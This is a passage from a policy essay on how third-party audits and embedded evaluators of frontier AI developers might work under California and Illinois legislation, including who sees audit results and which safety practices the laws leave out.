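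Developer A would find it easier to buy an audit than Developer B would. A already keeps records on all 40 of its promises, while B would have to pay for an investigation likely to reveal its poor record. If A buys an audit and B doesn't, the auditors will document A's two breaches in detail and won't examine B at all. A voluntary system can therefore repeat the watchdog groups' bias, even though auditors have better access.

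The public may not see the results, either. An audit report under AB 1405 has to cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, any remedies for deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Critics need that information, but the auditor delivers the report to the company. SB 813 requires each verification organisation to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report doesn't have to include its findings about any particular developer. Critics could ask every large developer to publish its audit reports or confirm that it has none, and report a refusal as they would any other missing disclosure.

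Compulsory audits will begin in Illinois, where SB 315 requires them annually from 2028. The largest developers do business in both Illinois and California, so they may need an audit whatever California requires. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept substantially similar audits where practicable, so a company might be able to use one audit for both states.

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators and that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of them, though neither has a legal duty to do so. Anthropic has proposed legal terms for independent evaluators that go further than California's on publication, quoted in *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, could question its staff, and would then publish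 a review saying whether they disagreed with the company's main claims. They would have to keep trade secrets but could publish concerns about how the company had treated them. A critic could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to give their embedded evaluators those terms now.

### Above the legal minimum

An auditor who checks compliance with the law will have little to say about practices the law leaves out. Stanford Law School's analysis of SB 53 points out that the act doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, require the ability to shut one down or demand monitoring in real time. California may add a shutdown duty. Meanwhile, critics can press each company on practices that no auditor has the authority to demand. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations for July 2026 include several:

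- Anthropic, besides restoring its pledge to pause, should replace qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones.
- OpenAI should end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and should assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely.
- Google DeepMind should say which internal body can stop a release without the executives' agreement.
- Meta should strengthen its protection for whistleblowers, which the institute says its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines.
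- xAI should build a substantial safety team and tie its danger thresholds to decisions about release.

An auditor could establish whether OpenAI's leaders followed the company's procedure when they overrode the safety group, but critics, shareholders and legislators have to judge whether the leaders should have that power. Critics also have to judge whether a framework is any good, since a company can keep every promise in a weak framework and pass its audit.

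If auditors take over routine checks at the largest companies, watchdog groups could use the time they save to examine developers that the laws barely cover. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open model without asking its developer, and Mowshowitz mentions that the safety organisation Concordia recently evaluated DeepSeek. Evaluators can't force DeepSeek to change its next model, but they can warn companies that were about to build on the current one.
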